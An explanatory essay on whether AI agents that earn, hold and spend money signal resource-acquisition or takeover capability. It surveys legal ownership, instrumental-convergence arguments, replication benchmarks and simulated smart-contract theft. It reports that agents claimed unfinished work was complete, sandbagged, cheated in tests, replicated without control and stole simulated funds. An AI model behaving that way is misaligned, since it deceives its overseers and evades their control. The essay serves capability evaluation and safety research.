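# AI agents that earn, hold and spend money as evidence of resource-acquisition ability

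## What it means for an AI agent to earn, hold and spend money

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in a loop with tools so that it can act as well as answer questions. In the past few years, developers have let some agents handle money. One ran a small shop in an office, and others have had their own cryptocurrency wallets, at least in name. Economic agency is an agent's ability to earn, hold and spend money by its own decisions.

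People who work on AI safety follow these cases because money buys computing power, human labour and access to services. Gaining such things, known as resource acquisition, can serve almost any further goal. The most extreme concern is takeover capability, the ability of AI systems to seize decisive power from humans, whether or not they would try. Nobody can safely observe that ability directly, so researchers look for evidence that is easier to get. *Project Vend*, an account of the office shop by the AI company Anthropic, calls a small vending business a "good preliminary test" of whether an AI can acquire and manage economic resources. How good a test it is depends on details that headlines about AI shopkeepers and AI millionaires tend to omit, including whose money the AI was using.

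### The agent and its scaffolding

A language model by itself only generates text, so Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 instructions and tools for running a shop. In the system prompt, they told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, started with a certain balance and would go bankrupt if that balance fell below zero. With its tools, it could search the web, use email, keep notes, message customers on Slack and change prices at the self-checkout.

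Suppose an employee asks on Slack for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. The program around the model adds the message to the model's input. The model outputs a search query in a format the program recognises, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the input. The next output might be an email to a supplier, and the one after that a reply to the customer. The agent runs the shop by repeating this cycle many times. It needs the notepad because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a month of trading exceeds that limit. The agent effectively loses any information from last week that it did not write down.

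A model's scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and procedures built around it. Anthropic attributes many of the shop's mistakes to inadequate scaffolding, and expects better prompts and business tools to fix a good part of them. That is plausible, but it makes any single result harder to interpret. A shop's failure is evidence about one model with one set of scaffolding, and the same model might do much better with a proper customer database.

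Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, and the agent could ask them questions for free. The agent's email tool could not send messages to the outside world, so Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without making this apparent to the agent.

### Earning, receiving and spending

An agent earns money when somebody pays for value it has delivered, such as a can of drink, a working piece of code or an article. It receives money when the payment has some other cause, such as a gift or seed capital like the office shop's opening balance. Some people consider Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, the first AI millionaire, and it mainly received its money. Crypto traders created and promoted a token in response to its posts, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, and the value of the bot's allocation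 rose to more than a million dollars.

Attracting gifts may be a separate ability, and for some routes to power it could matter more than skill at choosing merchandise. But people often give because they are curious about a new kind of recipient, so later chatbots that ask may get nothing. Trading is harder to classify. A trader delivers no product, but making a steady profit over many trades takes skill, whereas a large gain on one holding is mostly luck.

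A small sum an agent earned can therefore be better evidence of its ability to acquire resources than a large sum it was given. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) relay a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. If the developer's account is accurate, the agent earned that money. Qu and colleagues don't report what the posts cost to produce, so it is unclear whether the agent made a profit.

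Agents vary in how much discretion they have over spending. An agent with full discretion picks an item and pays for it, while an agent with none drafts an order and waits for a person to approve it. Many arrangements lie between, such as a daily cap or a list of permitted sellers. The office shop is hard to place on this scale because the agent decided what to stock and what to charge, but its orders went to Andon Labs rather than an outside wholesaler. Its choices are evidence of how good its commercial judgement was, but much weaker evidence that it could have completed the same purchases alone.

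*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that people will come to trust agents only to a limited extent and will not want to give them unlimited access to bank accounts and digital wallets. If so, the modest sums in many real-world records will partly reflect owners' caution.

### Who owns the money and who can move it

An agent can "hold" money in two senses. It can have legal title, meaning a court would enforce its ownership of the money, or it can have custody, meaning it can move the money. Someone with coins in their pocket usually has both. A cashier has custody of the cash in the till, but someone else owns it. For AI agents, title and custody are separate almost by definition.

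An AI agent cannot legally own money because it has no legal personality. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes owning property, entering contracts, and suing and being sued. Legal systems can grant it to anything, and have granted it to companies, some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Commission raises the possibility of granting it to AI but doubts that any current AI system is advanced enough to warrant it.

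Several American states have passed or proposed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood or ownership of assets. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, an entry in a legislative tracker, records a Tennessee law of April 2026 that excludes AI from the state code's definition of "person". Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill still pending in mid-2026, the state would not recognise AI systems as able to own, control or hold title to financial accounts and digital assets. It would attribute everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

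A person, a company or a trust normally owns what an agent earns. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI without an owner cannot set up a corporation under existing rules unless legal persons oversee its management, though a limited liability company with no members may offer a theoretical route. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that, in practice, shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

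Some legal writers want to change this. *How to Count AIs* proposes a special company form through which AIs could use property while their owners' other assets stay out of reach. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the hard case of an ownerless AI that seeks funding and pays its own server costs. It borrows from maritime law, under which the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue it when the owner is far away. These are still only proposals, and for now legal title is almost useless as a sign of capability because a human holds it however capable the agent is.

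Custody varies more, mainly because of cryptocurrency. A bank moves money on its customer's instruction and can refuse. A cryptocurrency is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Those computers accept a transfer if it carries a valid digital signature, which can only be made with a secret number called a private key. They don't check who or what made the signature, so a program with access to the key can move the funds without a bank account. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable a wallet controlled this way at the protocol level.

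No one can pick up a digital asset, so lawyers have had to work out what custody of one means. English law now treats control as the factual counterpart of physical possession, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report On Control Of Digital Assets* (2026) explains. Under the draft *Master Copy Principles plus Comments with Questions* (2022) from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on harmonising private law, a person controls a digital asset if they have the exclusive ability to transfer control to someone else, the exclusive ability to prevent others from obtaining substantially all of the benefit, and the ability to obtain substantially all of that benefit themselves.

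The draft concerns persons, so no agent could satisfy it in law, but it is still useful for judging whether an agent controls money in practice. If a developer keeps a copy of the private key, the agent's ability to transfer the money is not exclusive, even if it trades freely from day to day. Control is also distinct from ownership. Under the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, control only raises a presumption of ownership, which evidence can rebut. Where software has the key, the presumed owner would presumably be whoever runs the software.

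An agent may not have custody of a wallet that carries its name. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* described tokens worth millions of dollars arriving in Truth Terminal's wallet when the bot could not sign transactions.

Even real custody gives an agent less independence than the sellers of "agentic wallets" often claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet automates payments, so software can pay without a human approving each step. It does not make the model more intelligent, and an administrator can still switch off the server. Crypto is also not the only way for agents to handle money, since they have used conventional financial services through software interfaces. Qu and colleagues take the prospect of self-funding agents much more seriously, but they agree that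 shutting down the server can disable an agent whatever its balance.

### Identity checks

Banks check who a customer is before opening an account, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). A person typically shows a passport and proof of address, and a company names the people who own and run it. Payment firms and large cryptocurrency exchanges commonly make similar checks. An AI agent has no passport or social security number, and *The Agent Economy* concludes that it cannot use traditional financial services unless a legal entity sponsors it.

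A human can remove this obstacle in an afternoon by opening the account and giving the agent the login, but the agent's sales figures then won't reflect how hard that step would have been for it alone. Cryptocurrency is a partial workaround. Qu and colleagues point to services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and to emerging ones that sell cloud computing the same way, so an agent might in principle pay its own running costs without a bank. It would still need ordinary money to pay most landlords and wholesalers.

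A trial that measures business skill probably doesn't need to include the identity check, since failing it reveals nothing about how well an agent sets prices or manages stock. The check does belong in a test of takeover capability. An AI system gathering resources against its developers' wishes would have no cooperative sponsor, so it would have to recruit a human, use someone else's identity documents or deal only in cryptocurrency. Success at any of these would be a large part of what makes the system dangerous, and a trial in which people waived the check leaves out this hard part of the task.

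### Money as a proxy

A proxy is something observable that stands in for something that cannot be observed directly. It gives a false positive when it suggests a capability the agent lacks, as when an agent's wallet grows only because speculators find the agent amusing. It gives a false negative when it misses a capability the agent has. For example, a model that could run a profitable business may lose money because its scaffolding was poor, or earn nothing because nobody gave it an account.

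The Law Commission describes an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare spending as a proxy for their medical need. Black and White patients who had spent the same amount did not necessarily have the same needs, and the algorithm produced false negatives, identifying proportionately too few of the very sick Black patients. Spending was easy to count and partly tracked need, but it also tracked other things. Money in an agent's account likewise tracks things other than the agent's ability to acquire resources.

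Help from staff can make profit much weaker evidence of an agent's ability to gather resources. Suppose that 60% of agents with this ability would make a profit in a certain shop, and that 20% of agents without it would too, through luck. A profit then triples the odds that an agent has the ability (60 divided by 20), and a loss halves them (40 divided by 80). If staff step in whenever the business struggles, so that half of the agents without the ability also make a profit, the same profit raises the odds by only a fifth (60 divided by 50), and the accounts would look no different.

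The evidence therefore has to answer a comparative question. How far should a record of an agent handling real money change anyone's estimate of its ability to gather resources, and does such a record predict takeover capability better than a sandboxed test, in which the money, customers or services are simulated? The answer turns on facts that have to be established case by case:

1. Who supplied the capital? Seed money and gifts need separating from sales, and so does a rise in the price of something the agent already held.
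2. Who could move the money? This covers copies of the keys, the name on the bank account, spending caps and anyone with the power to approve or reverse a payment.
3. What did humans do? Opening accounts and carrying boxes count, and so does choosing which of the model's outputs to act on.
4. Did revenue cover all costs? Qu and colleagues call this the break-even condition: expected revenue at least covers the full cost of running the agent. A shop can show a profit on drinks and still fail it once somebody adds the bill for the model's computation, or puts a price on advice that the staff gave for free.

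## The argument from making money to taking power

An agent's earnings count as evidence of takeover capability only if something connects the two. The connecting argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system would need resources to take decisive power from humans.
2. Money buys most of those resources.
3. An agent that earns money without human help can gather money.
4. So earning money without human help is a sign of takeover capability.

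The conclusion is only that agents capable of a takeover would turn a profit more often than other agents, so many profitable agents could still be harmless. Even so, all three premises face serious objections. The argument grew out of a debate about whether AI systems would seek resources at all, which began long before AI agents were running shops.

### Would AI systems seek resources?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a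 March 2008 talk, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

In this argument, money matters as a means of getting other things. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors would help it win more games, so a rational robot would try to get both. Nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank, so on Omohundro's account it has a motive to steal as well as to trade.

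The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formulation in 2012. He argued that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad hopes to receive his pay every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

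Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments establish this. Many known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. He thinks language models understand morality too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what an agent using the same model would do after weeks of working towards a target.

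Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of the older view. He models an agent that always picks the option it judges to have the highest expected value, and he draws its final goals at random to represent our ignorance of them. In this model, power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that nobody can rank every set of options by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, whether a warehouse or a patent gives more power might depend on what the owner is trying to do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers randomly selected desires and finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping the same desires. Tarsney reads Gallow as not including power-seeking among the convergent goals.

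Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that sells drinks from a fridge has no such chance, so the theory predicts little about what it will do with the money it earns.

### Ability and inclination

These points concern whether an agent would be inclined to take power. An agent might be able to take power and never try, so someone who finds Thorstad persuasive can still accept that earnings are evidence of what an agent could do.

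Earnings are very poor evidence of whether an agent is inclined to seek power, though. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith sees the greatest existential risk as coming from AI systems that actively try to gain and keep power in ways their designers didn't intend. A shopkeeping agent that makes money is doing what its designers told it to do, and its profits would look the same whether or not it would take far more if it could.

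An agent's capability is much more worrying if the agent might be inclined to take over. That inclination doesn't have to arise on its own, because a person can give the agent a goal that requires resources. Qu and colleagues consider only self-funding agents that pursue goals set by developers, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. They warn that an agent optimising for revenue might discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer intended neither.

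Resource-seeking can also arise as a side effect of an ordinary task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system managing a supply chain, which might favour backup suppliers and dedicated computing power because they help it deliver goods on time. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents scored points only for hiding or finding each other, yet the hiders learned to lock movable blocks in place as barriers. This shows that training can produce control of resources without rewarding it directly, but not that agents would disempower people to gain more resources.

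### Making money as part of ARA

By 2023 researchers were testing some of the relevant abilities directly. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and said that an AI system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

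- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new systems and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

They worry that an AI system with these abilities could multiply outside human control, which would make it much harder to put a limit on what it might eventually do. The definition doesn't require an ability to escape from the developer, because someone might leak or steal the model anyway.

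Making money comes first on the list, but none of the 12 tasks in their pilot tests required an agent to earn any. The closest was setting up a Bitcoin wallet. A trial in which an agent runs a real business therefore covers something the pilot tests left out.

Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead, and let it continue from there. Nobody edits the refusals of an agent running a real shop. If it turns down a lucrative but dishonest deal, it earns less, so its earnings reflect both what it can do and what it is willing to do.

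Even full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would fall well short of takeover. Money is one part of ARA, which is itself at most one part of what a takeover would need. An AI system that pays for its own servers and moves between them would be hard to get rid of, but that wouldn't give it control of the world, just as it hasn't for the many criminal gangs that are also hard to get rid of.

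### Self-sovereign agents and the break-even condition

Qu and colleagues' paper of April 2026 puts the economic part at the centre. Their term "self-sovereign agent" means a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there:

- **Level 1:** The agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment.
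- **Level 2:** The agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its running costs.
- **Level 3:** The agent can also carry on elsewhere if someone shuts down the computer it runs on.
- **Level 4:** The agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. The AI agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office was at Level 1 because people supplied everything it needed to run, and strong sales would not have raised its level.

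Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for Level 2 as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a week. Each C is a cost over the same period:

- C_inf is the cost of inference, the computation a model performs whenever it produces output.
- C_tool is the cost of external tools and of paid access to other language models.
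- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts, including the extra model calls.

Anyone using the formula has to avoid counting failed model calls twice, since a provider's bill normally includes them. The formula also has no term for human labour, so it leaves out any free help from staff.

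The paper cites a developer's claim that his blogging agent earned about $200 in a week, and a claim by the AI company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. At that price, running an agent for all 168 hours of a week would cost $168, leaving roughly $32 of the $200.

The calculation combines one agent's revenue with a vendor's claim about the cost of a different system, so there may be no agent that made $32. If MiniMax's figure covers only inference, the other four costs must still be subtracted from the surplus. A running cost of about $1.19 an hour would reduce the surplus to zero. But an agent that finished its posts in 40 hours and then stopped would spend only $40 and keep $160.

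One week's takings can also overstate expected revenue, because people are more likely to post about a good week than a bad one. If the blogging agent earned $200 in half its weeks and $100 in the rest, its expected revenue would be $150 a week, which wouldn't cover even the $168.

### From $32 a week to decisive power

If the figure of $32 a week is right and the agent saves all of it, saving $1 billion would take about 600,000 years. Prices of large computing clusters vary, but $1 billion serves here as an illustrative round figure. The $1 million in a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has proposed for AI agents would cover only a thousandth of that price. Owning a cluster also falls far short of decisive power, since several companies own very large ones and do not have such power.

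One reply is that businesses grow. A weekly surplus of $32 would exceed $1 billion after doubling 25 times, which would take about two years if it doubled every month.

The hard part would be to keep doubling. If the blogging agent grew only by publishing more of the same, it would go from 2,000 posts a week to about 67 billion. It would run out of readers long before that, and the platform would probably ban it. To keep growing, it would have to move into larger markets, manage more complicated work and deal with competitors who had noticed it. A small profit from blogging is little evidence that it could do these things.

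Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can fund itself even if it is profitable in only one narrow area, or only some of the time. That makes Level 2 easier to reach, but it also weakens the third premise. "Can gather money" sounds like a general ability, whereas breaking even may show only that an agent has found one small niche. How an agent's surplus changes as it gets more capital is probably better evidence of general ability than the surplus itself.

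### Resources that money doesn't buy

The second premise is most plausible for computing power and routine labour. An agent with money can pay for servers, and Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. But command of an army and the authority of an elected government aren't normally for sale. Hired workers may also quit once the work puts them at risk of prison.

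Some ordinary purchases also depend on who the buyer is. According to Grey and Segerie, the main gaps in AI systems' ability to replicate autonomously include passing identity checks, setting up robust deployments and getting around realistic security.

Money can buy some of these things indirectly. An agent could pay a person to pass an identity check, and rich people have long turned money into political influence. Turning influence into control is much rarer, and the people who manage it usually also have soldiers, an office or a large following. An agent that can price drinks may not know how to turn influence into control. The premise that money leads to power therefore holds reasonably well for the early stages of gathering resources and badly for the final ones.

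The first premise has a different problem, which is that an AI system might already have the resources a takeover would need. A company could run its best model on thousands of chips and give it access to internal software, and a government could connect a model to military systems. An AI system in that position would have no reason to start a business.

But people can withdraw what they have granted. Qu and colleagues stress that today's agents can keep running only as long as a human operator provides computing power and tools. Money that an agent controls could help replace that support. So earnings are most relevant to takeover scenarios in which an AI system operates outside its developer's control, and much less relevant to those in which it abuses access people have already given it.

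### Theft and human allies

An AI system might get money without selling anything, even outside its developer's control. METR (2024) initially thought that rogue AI agents might struggle to raise revenue, but came to think that even fairly weak ones could find significant sources of it. Its example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals email a company posing as someone it trusts and get it to send them money. With 5% of that market, AI agents would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the hypothetical blogging agent would clear less than $1,700 a year. The 5% is an assumption, so the estimate mostly reflects how much money there is to steal, not whether an agent could beat human criminals to it.

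One way to save the argument is to count stolen money as earnings. Kinniment and colleagues do something like this by giving cybercrime as an example of making money. But a responsible company won't let an agent defraud real people as a test, so field trials can only record lawful income. Lawful income is still somewhat informative, because fraud and honest business both require an agent to plan over many steps, write convincingly and recover from mistakes. The overlap is only partial, so an agent that sells drinks at a loss could still be very good at breaking into computers.

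Human allies could also make earnings unnecessary. A government backing an AI system could give it a data centre, and private supporters could give it money, much as crypto traders enriched Truth Terminal. A shop's profits are a poor measure of an agent's ability to win such support.

The possibility of taking power through theft or allies weakens the evidence from losses more than the evidence from profits. Suppose only 30% of agents capable of a takeover would make a profit in a lawful trial, because most are better at stealing or winning supporters, and 10% of other agents would. A profit then triples the odds that an agent is capable of a takeover (30 divided by 10), while a loss lowers them by only about a fifth (70 divided by 90). If the odds were one in a million before the trial, a profit would raise them to three in a million.

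## Sandboxed tests of the separate steps

A sandboxed test simulates the bank, the victims and the money, so it can give some indication of how good an agent is at stealing money, or whether it could get past a bank's identity check by itself. A lawful field trial can't show either. Evaluators usually split resource acquisition into steps, such as opening an account or renting a server, and test each one separately. This costs much less than running a shop for months, and evaluators can see where a failed agent got stuck.

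### The 2023 tasks

Kinniment and colleagues ran early pilot tests of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and tested each one once on each of 12 tasks. The easiest task was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included installing an open-source language model on a rented server and tricking a volunteer student into revealing login details. The tests were only partly sandboxed. Agents browsed real websites, but a human overseer checked actions that could affect the outside world, intercepted emails and played the student.

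The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password, and the other five successes came from the tasks of making a phone call and looking up information on the BBC and Wikipedia websites. No agent finished setting up a Bitcoin wallet. One created a wallet but got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access its credentials. No agent got the language model running on a server either, even though the researchers had supplied an Amazon cloud account.

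Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they considered easier than full ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should have managed most or all of them. They concluded that their four agents were far from capable of ARA, but didn't extend this conclusion to the next generation, because better scaffolding, further training or a larger model could change the result. Two years later, the best models were handling cryptocurrency transactions well.

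### RepliBench

That later finding comes from the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests from 2025. The Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its researchers started from the outcome they were worried about, an AI system copying itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities it would need:

- obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
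- installing itself on new computers
- obtaining money or computing power to run the copies
- keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control.

The Institute divided these abilities into 20 task families, with easier and harder variants. In one family, an agent had to sign up for Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it had to fool a simple identity check. Where possible, the Institute simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

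The best of the seven models tested had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 at the hardest setting. Pass@10 normally means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which makes it a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A pass@10 of 50% therefore requires p to be only about 6.7%, or one success in every 15 attempts.

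Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the step. An agent can fail nine times to set up a cryptocurrency wallet with almost no consequences. Nine failed identity checks at the same bank would probably get it blocked, and nine failed attempts to steal a model's weights would probably alert the developer's security team.

Models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent suitably sized servers and make cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, though real people may be harder to persuade because they can ignore or report a message. Every model failed the identity check completely. The Institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using traditional finance without human help, but it expected later models to do substantially better on the check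 because image generation had improved since the tests.

### Later results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These appear to be average success rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the pass@10 scores.

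The improvement is weaker evidence about making money than it appears, because the 11 evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing copies and keeping access, and the Institute doesn't list making money among them. Separate results by stage show that the top models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. There is no separate result for the identity check, so it's unclear whether models improved on it as expected. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, but that judgement may be out of date because models have improved since mid-2025.

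In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

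An AI system that spread this way would take computing power instead of renting it. It might never need to earn or hold money, so neither a shop's accounts nor a test of opening bank accounts would reveal this ability.

### What failing or passing a step shows

The Institute designed RepliBench to support an argument from inability. If an AI system needs every step on the list to replicate, and it can't do one of them, it probably can't replicate. A developer could use this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument could still apply to a model that passed 19 task families and reliably failed the last.

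The argument works only if the failed step is necessary, and the identity check may not be necessary, since an agent could use cryptocurrency or hire someone instead. Failing the check is good evidence that an agent can't open a bank account alone, but much weaker evidence that it can't gather resources.

A list of necessary steps can also go out of date, because somebody may build a service that does a step that used to stop agents. For the *Trends Report*, the Institute analysed more than 1,000 public connections that let AI systems use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly allowed agents to carry out actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data.

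Passing a test of every step is weaker evidence that an agent can succeed than failing one is that it can't, partly because a real attempt requires the steps in sequence. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps, and the chances are independent. It would complete all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, but a mistake that alerted somebody could end the attempt. Anthropic's small models seem to have had this sort of problem, since they could do the steps but struggled to finish the sequence.

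The tests are also easier than the real tasks. A simulated cloud provider has no fraud team, and an agent in a sandbox doesn't usually have to stay undetected for months. The AI Security Institute accepts in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without prompting.

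*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tried to test the second of these, the inclination. It argues that a high success rate at replication is not the same as a high risk of it. The researchers gave more than 20 agents realistic operational tasks and measured how often and how severely the agents replicated in an uncontrolled way. They report that significant risks were common under realistic operational pressures. The results are useful evidence of what agents do when copying themselves would help with a job, but weak evidence of whether they could pay for the copies.

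### Agents that don't try, and agents that cheat

An agent's failure is evidence of inability only if the agent tried. In the RepliBench runs, the Institute found several ways in which agents avoided a task:

- Some claimed to have completed it without taking any action.
- Some noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to go on.
- Some skipped important parts that seemed ethically dubious.
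- Some handed in incomplete work or stopped early, despite instructions not to.

A refusal in a simulation is hard to interpret. The agent might also refuse in the real world, which would make it less dangerous than its abilities suggest. Or it might act differently if it believed the task was real, or if someone trained it not to refuse. An evaluator who treats a refusal as proof of inability has to rule out both possibilities.

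The more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. The Institute has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model could sandbag without writing down its intention.

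Weak scaffolding can also make a model fail tasks it could otherwise complete. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal setup in late 2024, according to the *Trends Report*. The gap had narrowed by the time of the report, but testing a model with only basic tools may still underestimate what a determined developer could get it to do.

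Cheating, by contrast, inflates results. In cybersecurity tests that the Institute ran in 2026, each of the five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those tests didn't measure the ability to make money, but an agent that exploits a flaw in a simulated bank could likewise get credit for a step it can't do. Somebody therefore needs to read the transcripts of both passes and failures to find out what the agent did.

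### Measuring simulated theft in dollars

Most of these tests record only whether an agent completed a step. A December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, conducted under the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, measured how much money agents could steal in simulation. The agents attacked smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in a contract can let an outsider take the money in it. The researchers measured how much an agent could take through each flaw by running its attack on a private copy of the blockchain, the shared ledger that records the cryptocurrency, without touching real funds.

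The researchers started with 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models found working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550.1 million in simulated takings. Some models' training data might have included descriptions of these attacks, so the researchers also did a separate analysis of contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

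The $4.6 million doesn't show what an agent could earn. Xiao and colleagues gave the agents contracts already known to be vulnerable, which removed the cost of searching for them. They say they can't determine the profit for this reason. Two contracts also account for 92% of the total, and the other 17 were worth about $370,000 together.

The researchers found that the amount of money taken depended mainly on how much a contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was. A model that happens to solve one target that holds a lot of money will therefore look far more capable than one that solves several that hold little. For the same reason, their main trend, a doubling in the amount taken about every 1.3 months over a year, is an unreliable measure of how fast the models' skill was improving.

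However, counting dollars shows a difference that a success rate misses and that matters a great deal for resource acquisition. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for other places where the flaw applied.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether agents can make money. Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, with simulated takings of $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which left a surplus of $218, or about 6% of the cost.

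This barely meets the break-even condition, and only if the $3,476 spent on running the model is counted as the whole cost, which leaves out the researchers' time. The result also depends heavily on luck. An agent that found only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, would have lost almost $1,000. Two successes in 2,849 runs are too few to give a good estimate of expected revenue.

Xiao and colleagues expect attacks to become more profitable. Attackers could use better filters to skip contracts with nothing to find, and the median number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude. The total bill might not fall as quickly, because most of it came from runs that found nothing.

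Real attackers would also compete with each other. While the researchers were trying to arrange a rescue of the money exposed by one flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered it first and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. In a sandbox, an agent that finds a flaw gets the full value every time, but outside one it might be too late to get anything.

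The benchmark also started each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than a newly independent agent could expect to have. The study is good evidence that agents in late 2025 could find new flaws worth money, at a cost close to what the flaws would fetch. It is weaker evidence that an agent with no money could have found the targets, paid for the search and kept the proceeds.

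## Simulated businesses and freelance jobs with known prices

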